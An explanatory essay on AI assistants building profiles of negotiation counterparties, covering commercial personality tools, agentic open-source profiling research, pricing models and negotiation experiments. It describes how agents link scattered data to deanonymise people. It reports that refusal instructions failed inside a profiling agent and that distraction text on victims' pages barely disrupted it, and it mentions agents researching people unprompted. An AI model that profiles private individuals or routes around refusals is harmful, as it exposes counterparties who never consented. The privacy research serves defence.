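# Should AI assistants build profiles of counterparties to give better strategic advice?

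## What a counterparty profile is and how an assistant makes one

A counterparty profile is a set of facts and inferences about one identified person, assembled to predict or influence what that person will do. Negotiators and salespeople made them by hand long before AI. An AI assistant can now make one in minutes for most people who have left some public trace. Disagreement about the practice starts with the fact that the profile serves the person who requests it but describes someone who didn't ask for it.

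Suppose a woman is selling her used car. She gives an assistant the name of the man who is coming to see it on Saturday and asks how to get the best price. The assistant could answer her question in several ways. Without looking him up, it could suggest that she check what similar cars sell for, decide on the lowest price she would take, and have the service record ready. It could read the messages he has already sent her and point out that he asked twice whether she could hand the car over this week. It could search his name and find that he runs a dealership and so knows the market better than she does. Or it could assemble a dossier with his address, his likely income, his recent divorce, a post about the van that broke down, an estimate of the most he would pay, and a script that exploits his need to get to work on Monday.

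The woman is the *user*, the person the assistant advises. The *assistant* is an AI system that advises her or acts for her, usually a large language model (a program that learns to use language from large amounts of text) with search and other tools. The man is the *counterparty*, an identified person the user has to deal with, who may be an opponent, a negotiator or a colleague. A source states that he runs a dealership, so that is a fact. An *inference* is a conclusion about him that no source states, such as the most he would pay or a judgement that he is impatient or easily led. A *profile* contains both facts and inferences, often with little to show which is which.

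Lawyers call information about an identified or identifiable living person *personal data*. Humantic AI, a company that sells personality profiles of buyers to salespeople, says in its FAQ that European law treats public information about a person as personal data and that California's does not. Intelligence services call collecting and linking such information *open-source intelligence*, or OSINT. The CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024) defines it as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information", which includes records that somebody sells as well as pages that anybody can open.

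The same request raises different issues in different settings, and four settings cover most cases. In *the car sale*, a private person selling a used car asks about a named buyer. The two will probably meet only once. In *the supplier talks*, a company's purchasing employee asks about the named sales director on the other side. Both are professional negotiators, and each can expect the other to prepare. In *the pay talk*, an employee asks how to handle a named manager before asking for a rise. The manager has most of the power, and the two will keep working together whatever the answer. In *the tenancy dispute*, a tenant asks about a landlord, and in the reversed version the landlord asks about the tenant. The landlord could lose money and the tenant could lose a home, though an assistant could search in much the same way for either of them.

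### What a profile is not

General strategic advice doesn't depend on who the counterparty is, so it involves no profile, even if the user names the person. For example, the advice to know your lowest price before the buyer arrives applies to any buyer.

Sellers of business software already treat research on a company as separate from research on a person. According to destinationCRM's *LinkedIn Adds Lead IQ and Enhanced Account IQ to Sales Navigator* (2024), LinkedIn's sales tool has one AI feature, Account IQ, for target companies and another, Lead IQ, which summarises an individual's experience, achievements, interests and activities. This separation works for a large supplier but not for a landlord who owns two flats in his own name, because researching his business also means researching him.

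An assistant's memory of its user differs from a counterparty profile because the user takes part in the conversation and has some idea of what she has told the assistant. But that memory also collects information about other people. An employee who complains about her manager every week for a year has supplied the material for a profile of him, though nobody meant to make one.

Continuing surveillance is the hardest practice to distinguish from profiling. An assistant makes a profile at the user's request for a particular deal, whereas surveillance is ongoing. Salesforce's *What is LinkedIn Sales Navigator & How Does it Work?* lists, among the features of every plan, real-time alerts when an important lead posts on LinkedIn or changes jobs. Humantic AI refreshes its insights automatically whenever new public signals appear. In products like these, monitoring continues by default until someone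 decides to stop it.

### Facts about the role and facts about the person

Some facts in a profile concern the counterparty's position or their work in it, such as whether a sales director has authority to sign a contract of a given size or which deals she closed last year. Others would still apply to her outside the job, such as debts, a divorce or a bad temper.

| Case | Facts about the role | Facts about the person |
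|---|---|---|
| Car sale | Whether the buyer is a dealer; what he has offered so far | Debts, divorce, how he gets to work |
| Supplier talks | Authority to sign, past deals, when the sales quarter ends | Temperament, hobbies, family |
| Pay talk | Say over the budget, date of the pay round, earlier decisions on rises | Health, marriage, fear for his own job |
| Tenancy dispute | Ownership of the flat, earlier rulings against the landlord | The landlord's debts, age, family quarrels |
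| Tenancy dispute, reversed | Rent record, terms of the lease | The tenant's illness, loss of work, religion |

Some entries in the right column are *sensitive traits*, facts about health, religion, politics, sexuality, ethnicity and the like, which law and custom protect more strongly. People also differ in how much there is to record about their role. A sales director has a long public record in her job, but a man buying a car has hardly any role, so a profile of him longer than a few lines will be about his private life.

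Temperament can fall on either side of this distinction. A colleague's description of how a manager runs meetings is ordinary workplace knowledge, because everyone on the team can see it, but an agreeableness score computed from his LinkedIn page is not. Role facts are also not always the useful ones. A negotiator would most like to know the other side's *reservation price*, the worst price at which that side would still agree, and in the car sale the broken-down van is more directly relevant to that price than anything about the buyer's role. Commercial tools do not separate the two kinds of fact much. Humantic AI's description of "buyer intelligence" lists seniority and authority alongside interests and hobbies.

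### From a name to advice

Starting from a name, an assistant builds and uses a counterparty profile in five stages: collecting, linking, inferring, advising and storing. The user, the assistant or the company behind it could choose to do less at each stage.

Collecting information used to be the expensive part of profiling someone. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent, a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to measure how much a stranger could learn about a person from little more than a full name and an affiliation. The agent produced a profile within ten minutes for under three dollars, and they put its factual accuracy above 90%. The paper is mainly concerned with attackers who would use a profile for phishing or harassment, though it also considers headhunters screening candidates. A user preparing for a negotiation needs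 the same first steps. The remaining choice is which sources to search, such as the user's own correspondence, the counterparty's professional page, court records or a relative's holiday photographs.

Linking means deciding that these pieces of information all belong to the same person. Many people share a name, and if an assistant attaches a stranger's bankruptcy to the car buyer, the error will affect everything that follows. Linking can also remove anonymity. Chen and colleagues describe a student who hides her name on a screenshot of a conference acceptance and, in another post, praises the food near campus. The platform shows her region, the city there has only one university, and the conference publishes its list of papers. An agent can combine these details to find her name.

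The same paper describes a shallower and a deeper form of inference. The shallower form draws on a single text. For example, a blogger complains about waiting to make a hook turn, mentions what the shop now charges for "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A language model infers that the writer is a woman of 45 to 50 living in Melbourne, though she has stated none of this. The deeper form is *aggregation*, which combines scattered facts to reveal more than each does alone. Chen and colleagues reserve their highest tier for aggregation and stress that the result exists in no single source. The result is therefore hard to check, and hard for the counterparty to correct, because there is no page he could ask anyone to take down.

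An assistant uses the profile to make recommendations, and one profile can support very different ones. It may suggest bringing a cost breakdown because it believes a sales director likes numbers, or waiting until the end of the month because it believes she is behind on her mortgage. The assistant may give the user only the suggestion to wait, without mentioning the mortgage, which leaves the user no chance to ask whether the belief behind it is true.

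How a profile is stored affects how long it lasts and who else can get it. Humantic AI connects to Salesforce and HubSpot, where firms keep customer records, exports its reports as files, and lets customers share profiles through public links. The people it profiles can opt out, but this helps only those who know that the company has a profile of them. Deleting the source material may not remove the profile either. Chen and colleagues found that AI-based aggregators often kept showing assembled profiles, including phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts.

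### Products that already do this

Negotiators were advised to study their opponents before profiling software existed. O'Reilly's *On Profiling*, a chapter from the handbook *Negotiation Booster*, recommends a "360-degree analysis" of the other negotiator that covers personality traits and "ego maturity level", and sums up its view as "Work the man, not the case". The commercial tools can do this kind of analysis even if the user has never met the other negotiator.

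Most of them use DISC, which sorts people by dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Crystal, one of the better-known vendors, explains in *Our Technology* that it predicts a person's type from signals such as job titles, skills and industries, and it publishes some of the weights. "President" adds 13.14 towards dominance, "therapist" 13.23 towards steadiness, and "publicist" 28.97 towards conscientiousness. These weights describe people with a given title as a group, so to the extent that a prediction relies on them, two therapists with similar pages get similar types, however differently they negotiate.

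The advice depends on the counterparty's type. Crystal's *How to Negotiate With Different Personalities* tells the user to skip small talk with a dominant counterpart and not give in too easily, to keep up the momentum with an influential one, to build rapport with a steady one and avoid pressing for a quick decision, and to send a conscientious one plenty of data beforehand. Each of these is general advice that can be written without a profile. The profile selects which of the four the user gets, so a wrong type produces advice suited to a different kind of person. Crystal's *Playbook Library* has templates for resolving conflict, working together and leading a team as well as for negotiation, so it covers colleagues as well as customers. *Connect with prospects by using AI to reveal their personalities*, an article from MDRT, an association of financial advisers, recommends Crystal to members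 for its tips on what motivates and stresses a client.

Humantic AI says it needs even less to start with, only an e-mail address. Its guide *How To Negotiate Better Using Personality AI* demonstrates the method on two real, named executives. The tool classes one as friendly and relationship-minded, so the guide advises the salesperson to open with pleasantries and, when the executive balks at the price, to hold firm, pause, and suggest talking it over with a coffee. It classes the other as a "Commander" who decides fast, avoids risk, and will probably never come round if the first meetings leave him unconvinced. The guide's general tips include "twist the knife where you need to".

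Users can also build a profiling tool themselves. In NegoAI's podcast episode *AI Agents for Negotiation Intelligence*, a negotiation consultant sets up a chain of AI agents that derives a psychological profile from a LinkedIn page and writes a report. When he tries it on himself, the report gives his DISC type, his scores on the Big Five (the five broad traits that academic psychologists mostly use), his style in conflicts and a strategy for dealing with him. A later episode, *Building a Negotiation Workflow*, combines this with a preparation tool and runs it on a role play. The resulting Word document adds the other side's estimated BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or what a party will do if the talks fail), its likely biases, points of leverage and an opening offer, nearly all of it inferred.

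The makers' accuracy claims vary, sometimes within one company. Crystal's technology page gives about 85%, judged against what people and their peers report, while its help centre gives an average of 80%. The figure is about 95% for people who have taken Crystal's own test, which a counterparty has little reason to do. Humantic AI also claims more than 85% and cites a study of 120 people in which its predictions correlated with observed behaviour at 0.71 on average. That would be a strong result for a personality measure, but would still leave about half of the variation between people unexplained. The company admits that thin or ghostwritten pages can make profiles less accurate, so it attaches a confidence score to each profile and refuses to analyse texts of under 300 words. The consultant at NegoAI warns that accuracy "cannot be guaranteed" and that a LinkedIn page may not match the person.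 One customer, in TrustRadius' *Review of Humantic AI*, ran her own profile and came out as highly dominant, when she is primarily steady. Crystal's guide recommends skipping small talk with dominant people but not with steady ones, so someone who relied on that profile to negotiate with her would have started the wrong way.

### General assistants

A user no longer needs a specialised product for most of this. The two kinds of tool are also merging. Crystal now feeds its profiles into third-party AI platforms so that those platforms' answers fit the people a user works with, according to *Crystal Knows Review 2026*, a blog post from another vendor, ZoomInfo.

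General assistants have begun to work without being prompted. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots, a set of always-on agents in ChatGPT. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each agent has its own cloud computer, can reach more than 4,000 apps and learns its owner's preferences from feedback. When an agent has no task, it looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Keverenge (2026) adds in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that an agent monitors ongoing work in the background and carries context from ChatGPT into Slack and Teams.

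OpenAI demonstrated Dots on dinner orders, presentations and software bugs, not on sizing up opponents. But an agent with access to a user's mail, calendar and browser has what it needs to profile the people she is about to meet, and it could start before she asks. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) stresses that users choose which apps to connect and define what an agent may do by itself. During proactive research the connections are read-only, so the agent cannot send a message or change a file. This protects the user from rash actions but does much less for the counterparty, because the agent needs only read access to collect information, link it and draw inferences. OpenAI also previewed specialist agents, each of which gets its own credentials and a single job from an employer, and procurement was one of the jobs OpenAI tested internally. A procurement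 agent would take the purchasing employee's place in talks with suppliers.

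## What the user gains from knowing the other side

How much a profile helps the user depends on what she learns from it. Knowing the counterparty's *interests*, meaning what he wants from the deal and why, can help her make the deal worth more to both of them. Knowing his reservation price mostly helps her take a larger share of what the deal is already worth. She may also learn his pressure points, such as a fear or an urgent need, which she could exploit to make him agree, but doing so adds no value to the deal.

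She can often use a single fact in all of these ways. In the car sale, the buyer's van has broken down and he needs to get to work on Monday. The seller could have the paperwork ready and let him drive the car away on Saturday, which takes her little effort and might be worth a slightly higher price to him. She could also conclude he would pay more than he admits, and refuse to come down. Or she could tell him somebody else is coming to see the car at four o'clock, whether or not that is true, and let him panic.

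Negotiators often miss each other's interests. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which the parties to one in five agreements wanted the same outcome on some issue and still failed to get it. Negotiators hide their reservation prices more deliberately, since an opponent could exploit them. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, calls knowing what an opponent will accept a huge advantage, because a negotiator can then choose the offer she likes best from those he would take.

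### What a reservation price is worth

A simple pricing model can quantify that advantage. Suppose a seller has an item that cost her nothing and that she has no use for. She names a single price, and the buyer takes it or leaves it. His value, the most he would pay, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and he buys if the price is no higher than his value.

Without a profile, she sells at price p with probability (100 − p)/100, so she expects to earn p × (100 − p)/100. She does best at a price of 50, where she sells half the time and expects to earn 25. The buyers who accept have an average value of 75 and pay 50, so they gain 25 on average. Only half of buyers accept, so a buyer's expected gain is 12.5 before anyone knows his value. The other half don't buy, even though nearly all of them would have paid something.

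With a perfect profile, she charges each buyer exactly his value. She always sells and expects 50, and the buyer gets 0.

Suppose instead that the profile is vaguer, and she learns only whether his value is above or below 50. If it is above, her best price is still 50, and now she is sure to sell. If it is below, her best price is 25, and she sells half the time. She expects 31.25 and the buyer expects 15.625, so both do better than with no profile. Nobody pays more than 50, and some people who would not have bought at 50 can now buy at 25.

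The buyer no longer benefits from the profile if it becomes more detailed. If the seller learns which quarter of the range his value falls in, she charges 75, 50, 25 or 12.5, and his expected gain from the purchase drops to about 10.2.

| What the seller knows | Her prices | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Above or below 50 | 50 or 25 | 31.25 | 15.625 | 46.875 |
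| Which quarter of the range | 75, 50, 25 or 12.5 | 39.06 | 10.16 | 49.22 |
| Exact value | His value | 50 | 0 | 50 |

All of this assumes that the profile is right. Suppose instead that the label "above" or "below" is right with probability q, and that the seller trusts it completely. When the buyer's value is above 50, she earns 50 if the label is right but only 25 if it is wrong, because she has sold too cheaply. When his value is below 50, she earns 12.5 on average if the label is right and nothing if it is wrong, because she has asked for more than he will pay. Taking the two halves of the range together, she expects

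½ × [50q + 25(1 − q) + 12.5q] = 12.5 + 18.75q.

When q is two thirds, this equals 25, which is what she would get with no profile. If q is lower, she would have done better not to look him up.

The loss comes from trusting the label too much. If the seller knows the label is right only 60% of the time, she should not drop her price to 25 for a buyer labelled "below", who still has a 40% chance of being above 50. Her best price after that label is 25/q, where q is the label's accuracy, or about 41.7. After "above" it is still 50. Her expected revenue is then 25q + 6.25/q, or about 25.4, which is slightly more than the 25 she would get without a profile and more than the 23.75 she gets by trusting the label fully. If the label is no better than a coin toss, her best price is 50 after either label, so she ignores it and loses nothing.

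To discount a guess properly, though, she has to know how often such guesses are right. An assistant that states flatly "he can afford more" doesn't tell her that. The accuracy figures that Crystal and Humantic AI publish don't either, because they are for personality types, not for what somebody would pay.

In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) proved a general result that covers this example. They considered every way in which information could divide buyers into groups, with the seller setting the best price for each group. Buyers never lose by buying, the seller earns at least as much as she would from a single price, and their combined gains are never more than the gains from selling to everyone who values the thing above its cost. They also showed that for each outcome within those limits, there is a division of buyers that produces it. In the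 example, the seller gets at least 25 and the two sides together get at most 50. If the seller gets exactly 25, the buyer could get anything from 0 to 25, depending on what the seller has learned.

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris's earlier working paper (2013) explains how buyers could get as much as 25. Each group would contain low-value buyers and as many higher-value buyers as possible while the seller is still willing to charge the low price. She then sells to everybody but earns no more than before. The user's assistant works for the seller, so it has no reason to sort buyers this way. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) gives counterexamples to one claim in the published paper and proposes a different definition of market segmentation to fix the problem. The figures in the table come from direct calculation, so they don't depend on that claim.

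The buyer has fewer options in the model than in most real bargaining, because he can't make a counter-offer or look at another car. A real buyer usually can, so the seller in the car sale would rarely get the full amount the car is worth to him, even if she knew it.

### Understanding the other side without a dossier

Negotiators can do better just by thinking about the other side. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) used three studies of MBA students to compare perspective-taking (working out what the other person thinks and wants) with empathy (connecting with what they feel).

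In two of the studies, pairs of students negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they couldn't agree on price alone. But the buyer wanted to hire managers for the station, and the seller was planning a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards. A pair could agree on a lower price plus a job if they found out about each other's plans.

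In the first study, 24 of 35 pairs managed this. Pairs who scored higher on a perspective-taking questionnaire were more likely to succeed, but when the researchers analyzed the two roles separately, only the buyer's score predicted success. Galinsky and colleagues attribute this to the buyer's role in drawing out information, since the seller's plans are no use to a buyer who doesn't ask about them or doesn't see why they matter.

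The second study tested whether instructions could produce the same effect. Among 76 pairs, some buyers read a few lines telling them to think about the seller's interests and purposes, others read lines about the seller's feelings, and the rest focused on their own role. The perspective-taking pairs reached a deal in 76% of cases, the empathy pairs in 54%, and the control pairs in 39%. The difference between perspective-taking and control was statistically significant, but the difference between perspective-taking and empathy was not. Sellers were most satisfied with how empathic buyers treated them and least satisfied with how control buyers did.

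In a third study, 73 pairs negotiated as a recruiter and a job candidate with eight issues to settle. The candidate cared more about the bonus and the recruiter cared more about holidays, so both could gain by trading one for the other. Recruiters who took the candidate's perspective reached deals worth an average of 12,150 points to the pair, out of a possible 13,200, compared with 10,961 in the control group. They also earned more for themselves, 6,220 points against 5,515, and their candidates did better too. Recruiters who had read the instruction about empathy earned 5,092, and their candidates earned 6,619. The drop in those recruiters' earnings from the control group could be due to chance.

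These negotiators worked from a few lines of instruction, their own role sheet and the conversation, without a profile of the other person. An assistant could give any user much the same instruction without searching for anything. In the pay talk, for example, it might ask the employee what her manager has to justify to his own boss. However, the students were playing roles, and real people's interests are harder to guess than those written into an exercise.

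Computer scientists have studied a related problem in *automated negotiation*, where programs bargain by exchanging offers. A program usually has to estimate its opponent's preferences, which researchers call *opponent modelling*. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes one current method. The program keeps a list of hypotheses about how much each issue matters to the opponent and which options he prefers. After each round, it updates the likelihood of each hypothesis based on his offers and his words. For example, if a supplier gave way on delivery dates three times but never on payment terms, the program would infer that payment matters more to him.

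Such a program has to assume something about how the opponent bargains, and the assumption may be wrong. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, list several common assumptions, such as that an opponent's first offer is the one he likes best, or that he offers most often what he values most. They also note that the top three programs in an international competition in both 2010 and 2011 did no opponent modelling, yet beat programs that did. One reason is that a poor model can keep suggesting offers the opponent dislikes. Another is that building the model takes time the program could spend trying out more offers. A bad label can likewise hurt a seller who trusts it in the pricing example.

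### Language models as negotiators and advisers

Language models are good at working out what the other side wants, but they have been less good at using that knowledge to get better deals. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues had pairs of AI agents with private priorities negotiate ten terms of a car deal, including price, delivery date, model and warranty. In some trials, the researchers gave one or both agents an accurate ranked summary of the other's priorities. They ran 100 trials for each arrangement and scored each result from 0, where an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

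| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Total | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069, which is probably a real effect. The seller's score fell by 0.044, which is small enough that chance could explain it. Informed agents mostly identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the talks, but the selling agent then tended to give the buyer what he wanted without asking for anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on how much either cared about price.

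Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by making the agents state, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted for it. Among informed agents, the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient. The experiments used Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, two open models from 2025, and stronger models may already handle this better. A user can still watch for the mistake. If an assistant finds that the sales director in the supplier talks wants a long contract, the purchasing employee should ask for a lower price in exchange instead of offering the long contract out of goodwill.

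The result of a negotiation depends on more than what an agent knows. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that warmth and dominance also influenced outcomes in a large competition between AI negotiators.

Another difficulty is that users often don't follow good advice. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. In one game they could use an AI adviser that suggested moves, in another a coach that commented on their own proposals, and in a third a delegate that played for them. The same model powered all three. People liked the adviser best, with 44% preferring it and 19% preferring the delegate, but only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. This result comes from one stylised game and may not hold in other kinds of negotiation.

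Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how players used the suggestions. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than the players' own proposals did, but players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored them. Delegates made better offers available to everyone, which also raised gains by 21.6% for people who weren't using one. The game didn't include any player's name, job or past, so these gains didn't come from personal profiles.

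A prototype by Žust, Grobelnik and colleagues, in *Towards AI-Powered Real-Time Negotiation Agent*, comes closest to the car sale. It transcribes a conversation, keeps a running description of what the other person wants, and gives advice on request. In their demonstration, a seller asks $6,000 for a used car and wants at least $5,000. The buyer says his budget is around $4,500 but reacts well to the offer of a free oil change. The tool notes both points and recommends small incentives instead of a large price cut, and the two settle at $5,100 with the oil change. The dialogue was simulated and nobody compared it with an unaided sale, so it can't establish that the advice helps, but it shows how an assistant could model a buyer entirely from what he says to the seller.

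Professional negotiators seem to want roughly this kind of help. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, worked with 32 humanitarian negotiators, who bargain with armed groups and governments for access to people in need. They interviewed 14 about their work and had the other 18 prepare a case, first with ChatGPT and then with a purpose-built tool. The tool set out the facts and norms the parties shared, the points at which each side would walk away, and the risks of different compromises, but it didn't recommend a strategy.

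The negotiators mostly preferred to see options and risks and make the choice themselves. They wanted information about the other side as a check on their own research. One wanted to show an AI what he had on a counterpart and ask, "Is there anything out there I've missed?" They accepted that the AI would make mistakes, because they already verify information with colleagues and local contacts. They were more worried about novices, who might not notice an error, and they complained that ChatGPT sounded certain and rarely asked about missing information. Ma and colleagues studied what negotiators want, not whether they got better deals. A private person selling a car has no team to check an assistant's guesses, so a confident mistake is a greater risk for her than for these professionals.

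### When both sides profile

Much of the advantage of knowing the other side's reservation price, the worst price they would accept, is lost if they also know yours. Say a seller would accept $4,000 for her car and the buyer would pay up to $5,000, which leaves $1,000 to divide between them. If only one of them knows the other's limit, that person can hold out for nearly all of the $1,000. If both know, neither can bluff about what they would accept, and the price depends on other things, such as who can wait longer or has another offer.

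The two may then settle on about the same price as if neither had looked the other up, but each now has a file on the other. Each still has a reason to build a profile, because it protects them if the other side has one and gives them an advantage if the other side doesn't. The cost will deter few people, since Chen and colleagues' agent produced a profile for under three dollars.

Two people who can both see that a deal is possible are less likely to lose it by bluffing. Knowing each other's interests seems even more useful. In the experiment by Cosentino and colleagues, the total score was highest when both agents knew the other's priorities, and the deals came closer to the best available combinations. But the total rose by only about 5%, and the buyer took all of the gain, while the seller ended up slightly worse off.

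Profiling also gives people a reason to hide things. Bergemann and colleagues note that consumers have an incentive to conceal how much they value a product if they expect a seller to use that information against them, even if an intermediary collects it for their benefit. The same reasoning applies to interests. A buyer who suspects that mentioning his van will cost him money won't mention it, so the seller won't know to offer him the car on Saturday. If such concealment became common, profiling would make deals worse, though none of the experiments above let people adapt to profiling over time.

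Some of the humanitarian negotiators had a different worry about everyone using the same tools. One thought negotiators would lose some of the thought process, and another thought they would find fewer creative ways out of a deadlock. Two assistants trained on similar material might well suggest the same compromise to both sides. That would speed up a routine purchase but do little to resolve a dispute in which the usual compromises have already failed.

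### Asking the counterparty

The user can also ask the counterparty what he wants, but people often don't answer such questions fully. Yang and Nyarko explain that both sides share the benefit of an honest answer, but only the person who gives it risks having it exploited. A buyer with an urgent deadline keeps quiet about it because the seller could hold out for more money.

The experiment removed most of that risk by having an AI ask the question after the negotiation. Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain by text chat. In half of the experiment, their agreement was final. In the other half, an AI then interviewed each side separately and in confidence, and suggested a revised deal that would take effect only if both accepted. The buyer could safely mention the deadline because the price was already settled. The AI had the record of the negotiation and what each side chose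 to tell it, but not their confidential instructions.

Both sides accepted the AI's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 pairs and fell slightly in the other two, so almost none of the improvement came from moving money from one side to the other. The proposals added terms about payment, timing and help with the transfer, while only 16% of these pairs' original agreements had contained any terms besides price. Participants who had the interview rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who didn't.

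The satisfaction figures may overstate the benefit. The comparison group was not interviewed, so some of the difference could come from the attention, or from hearing that an offer was good for both sides. The experiment also used a single fictional sale with modest stakes. But the acceptance rate was far higher than earlier software had achieved. In one earlier system that Yang and Nyarko describe, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. That system relied on preferences people had entered before negotiating, and it required them to reopen talks with each other.

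The timing of a question matters even without an intermediary. In another experiment that Yang and Nyarko discuss, suppliers in an auction knew which project location the buyer would value most. When asked before the auction, 42% recommended it, compared with 94% of winning suppliers asked afterwards, when the recommendation could no longer lower their price. In the supplier talks, the purchasing employee could therefore settle the price first and then ask the sales director what would make the contract easier to deliver.

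Asking works much less well for reservation prices, because buyers have a reason to understate what they would pay and sellers have a reason to overstate what they need. In the demonstration by Žust and colleagues, the man with a budget of "around $4500" went on to pay $5,100. A profile offers something here that a question doesn't, but this is also where the user's gain is most likely to be the counterparty's loss. None of these experiments compared a researched profile of a real person with a well-timed question, so they don't show how much a profile would add. The gains they measured came mostly from understanding interests, which negotiators learned by thinking, listening or asking.

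A search is more useful when the counterparty might lie about something the user can check in a record. In the tenancy dispute, the landlord may say he has never lost a case over a deposit, and the tenant can check that against earlier rulings without learning about the landlord's debts or family.

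## How accurate an AI-made profile is

AI-made profiles are usually right about what someone has published or where they work. They are much less reliable about what the person is like, and they seldom contain anything about money, which is often what a negotiator most wants to know.

### Facts about sixty people

The most detailed test of factual accuracy is *Profiling for Pennies*, by Chen and colleagues. They sort information about a person into three tiers by how much reasoning it takes to get. The first tier is facts that a source states outright, such as an e-mail address. The second is facts that a model infers from a single text, as with the blogger in Melbourne. The third is conclusions that an agent draws from several sources, as with the student who hid her name.

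For their first test, the researchers picked 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference, with their consent. The agent, IcebergExplorer, received only each person's name and main affiliation. Two people then checked every page and fact by hand. They removed duplicates and counted a fact as correct only if it was true and clearly about the right person. For about 30% of the samples, both people labelled the same samples, and they agreed on more than 95% of those.

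| Who made the profile | Facts per person | Correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Agent using Qwen3 | 19.2 | 78% | 2 minutes |
| Human analysts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The paper's headline result of over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under three dollars combines figures from different runs. The price is for Gemini, which took 21 minutes, while GPT-4o took five.

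With Gemini, the agent found about six times as many facts as the human analysts in roughly the same time, but about seven facts in each of its profiles were wrong, while the analysts made no mistakes. The analysts were three doctoral students in computer science, so a professional investigator might have found more. Someone who acts on five facts from one of the agent's profiles has about a 30% chance of relying on at least one that is false, if the errors are independent. Often they won't be, because one page about the wrong person can supply several false facts.

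In a second test, 30 volunteers of different ages, genders and occupations checked their own profiles. The agent, using GPT-4.1, spent six minutes on each person and found about 68 facts. The volunteers confirmed 92% of what it reported. However, only 70% of the web pages it cited as sources opened and were about the right person, and only 60% of the photographs were of the volunteer.

These figures don't carry over to people with little online presence. Chen and colleagues chose academics because universities and publishers put so much about them online, and they describe the result as close to a worst case for privacy. The volunteers were more varied, but the researchers warn that their samples are too small to generalise from. An agent would find less about a used-car buyer who has no staff page, publications or professional profile, and nobody has measured how much of what it found would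 be true.

When the study's researchers asked models about the academics without letting them search the web, some refused, but others answered. DeepSeek V3 never refused and gave about three facts per person, none of them correct. GPT-4o answered for nine people in ten and also got nothing right. With web search, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 71%, while DeepSeek V3's reached only 3%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. But users still can't tell from a fluent answer alone whether the assistant found anything about an obscure person.

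Accuracy also varied by topic. Averaged over the four models, the agent was right about 97% of accomplishments, 94% of relationships with family, friends and colleagues, 87% of locations and 74% of career details. For personality, values and beliefs, the average was 52%, with individual models ranging from 21% to 100%. Even the high scores in this last category are hard to interpret. An annotator can check a job title against an employer's website but can't check someone's values that way, and so may have accepted a claim because it fitted the sources.

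Two of the four models found no facts about money, and three found none about health. A seller who wants to know what a buyer can afford may therefore get nothing. For one volunteer, however, the agent used posts about cafés and expensive restaurants to work out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a likely wealth bracket, all of which the volunteer confirmed. Even a correct wealth bracket doesn't show how much someone would pay for a particular car.

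The profiles did help to predict what people would like. The researchers generated job, product and headline suggestions for each volunteer, half of them using the profile, and had the volunteer choose the most appealing without knowing which were which. Volunteers chose the profile-based suggestions over those made with no information about them 87% to 90% of the time. This is good evidence that profiles can help tailor a sales pitch, but weaker evidence that they help in bargaining, since none of the volunteers had to give anything up.

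### Attempts to block the agent

Chen and colleagues also tried to stop their agent by giving the models a standing instruction to refuse requests to profile private individuals or infer sensitive facts about them. The instruction had almost no effect. Across four models and four stages of the agent's work, the only refusals came from GPT-4o at a single stage, where it refused about 7% of requests. The researchers attribute this to the models receiving each request as a routine processing step rather than a direct question about a person.

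How a company builds a product made more difference, at least in one case. Gemini's own research mode refused to profile any of the 30 academics, but the same model refused for only one when it ran inside the agent.

The people profiled could do little by themselves to stop the agent. The researchers tried adding false information to a personal page, and also text meant to distract a model from its task, but neither method disrupted the agent more than 0.23% of the time. Removing material at the source worked better. The researchers helped volunteers send erasure requests, using the agent's report as evidence, and the publishers took down the original pages and later the copies. But a counterparty can only do this if they know which pages a profile draws on.

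### Inferring attributes and identifying accounts

Computer scientists were building programs to guess an author's age and gender by 2013. Research on what language models can infer began with *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which treated the ability as a threat to privacy and tested models on 520 real Reddit profiles labelled with eight personal attributes. According to the summary in *SPARC* (2026), the models could infer these attributes from the text without having memorised it in training. A model can therefore use only a few messages to draw conclusions about their writer, even if that person did not appear in its training data.

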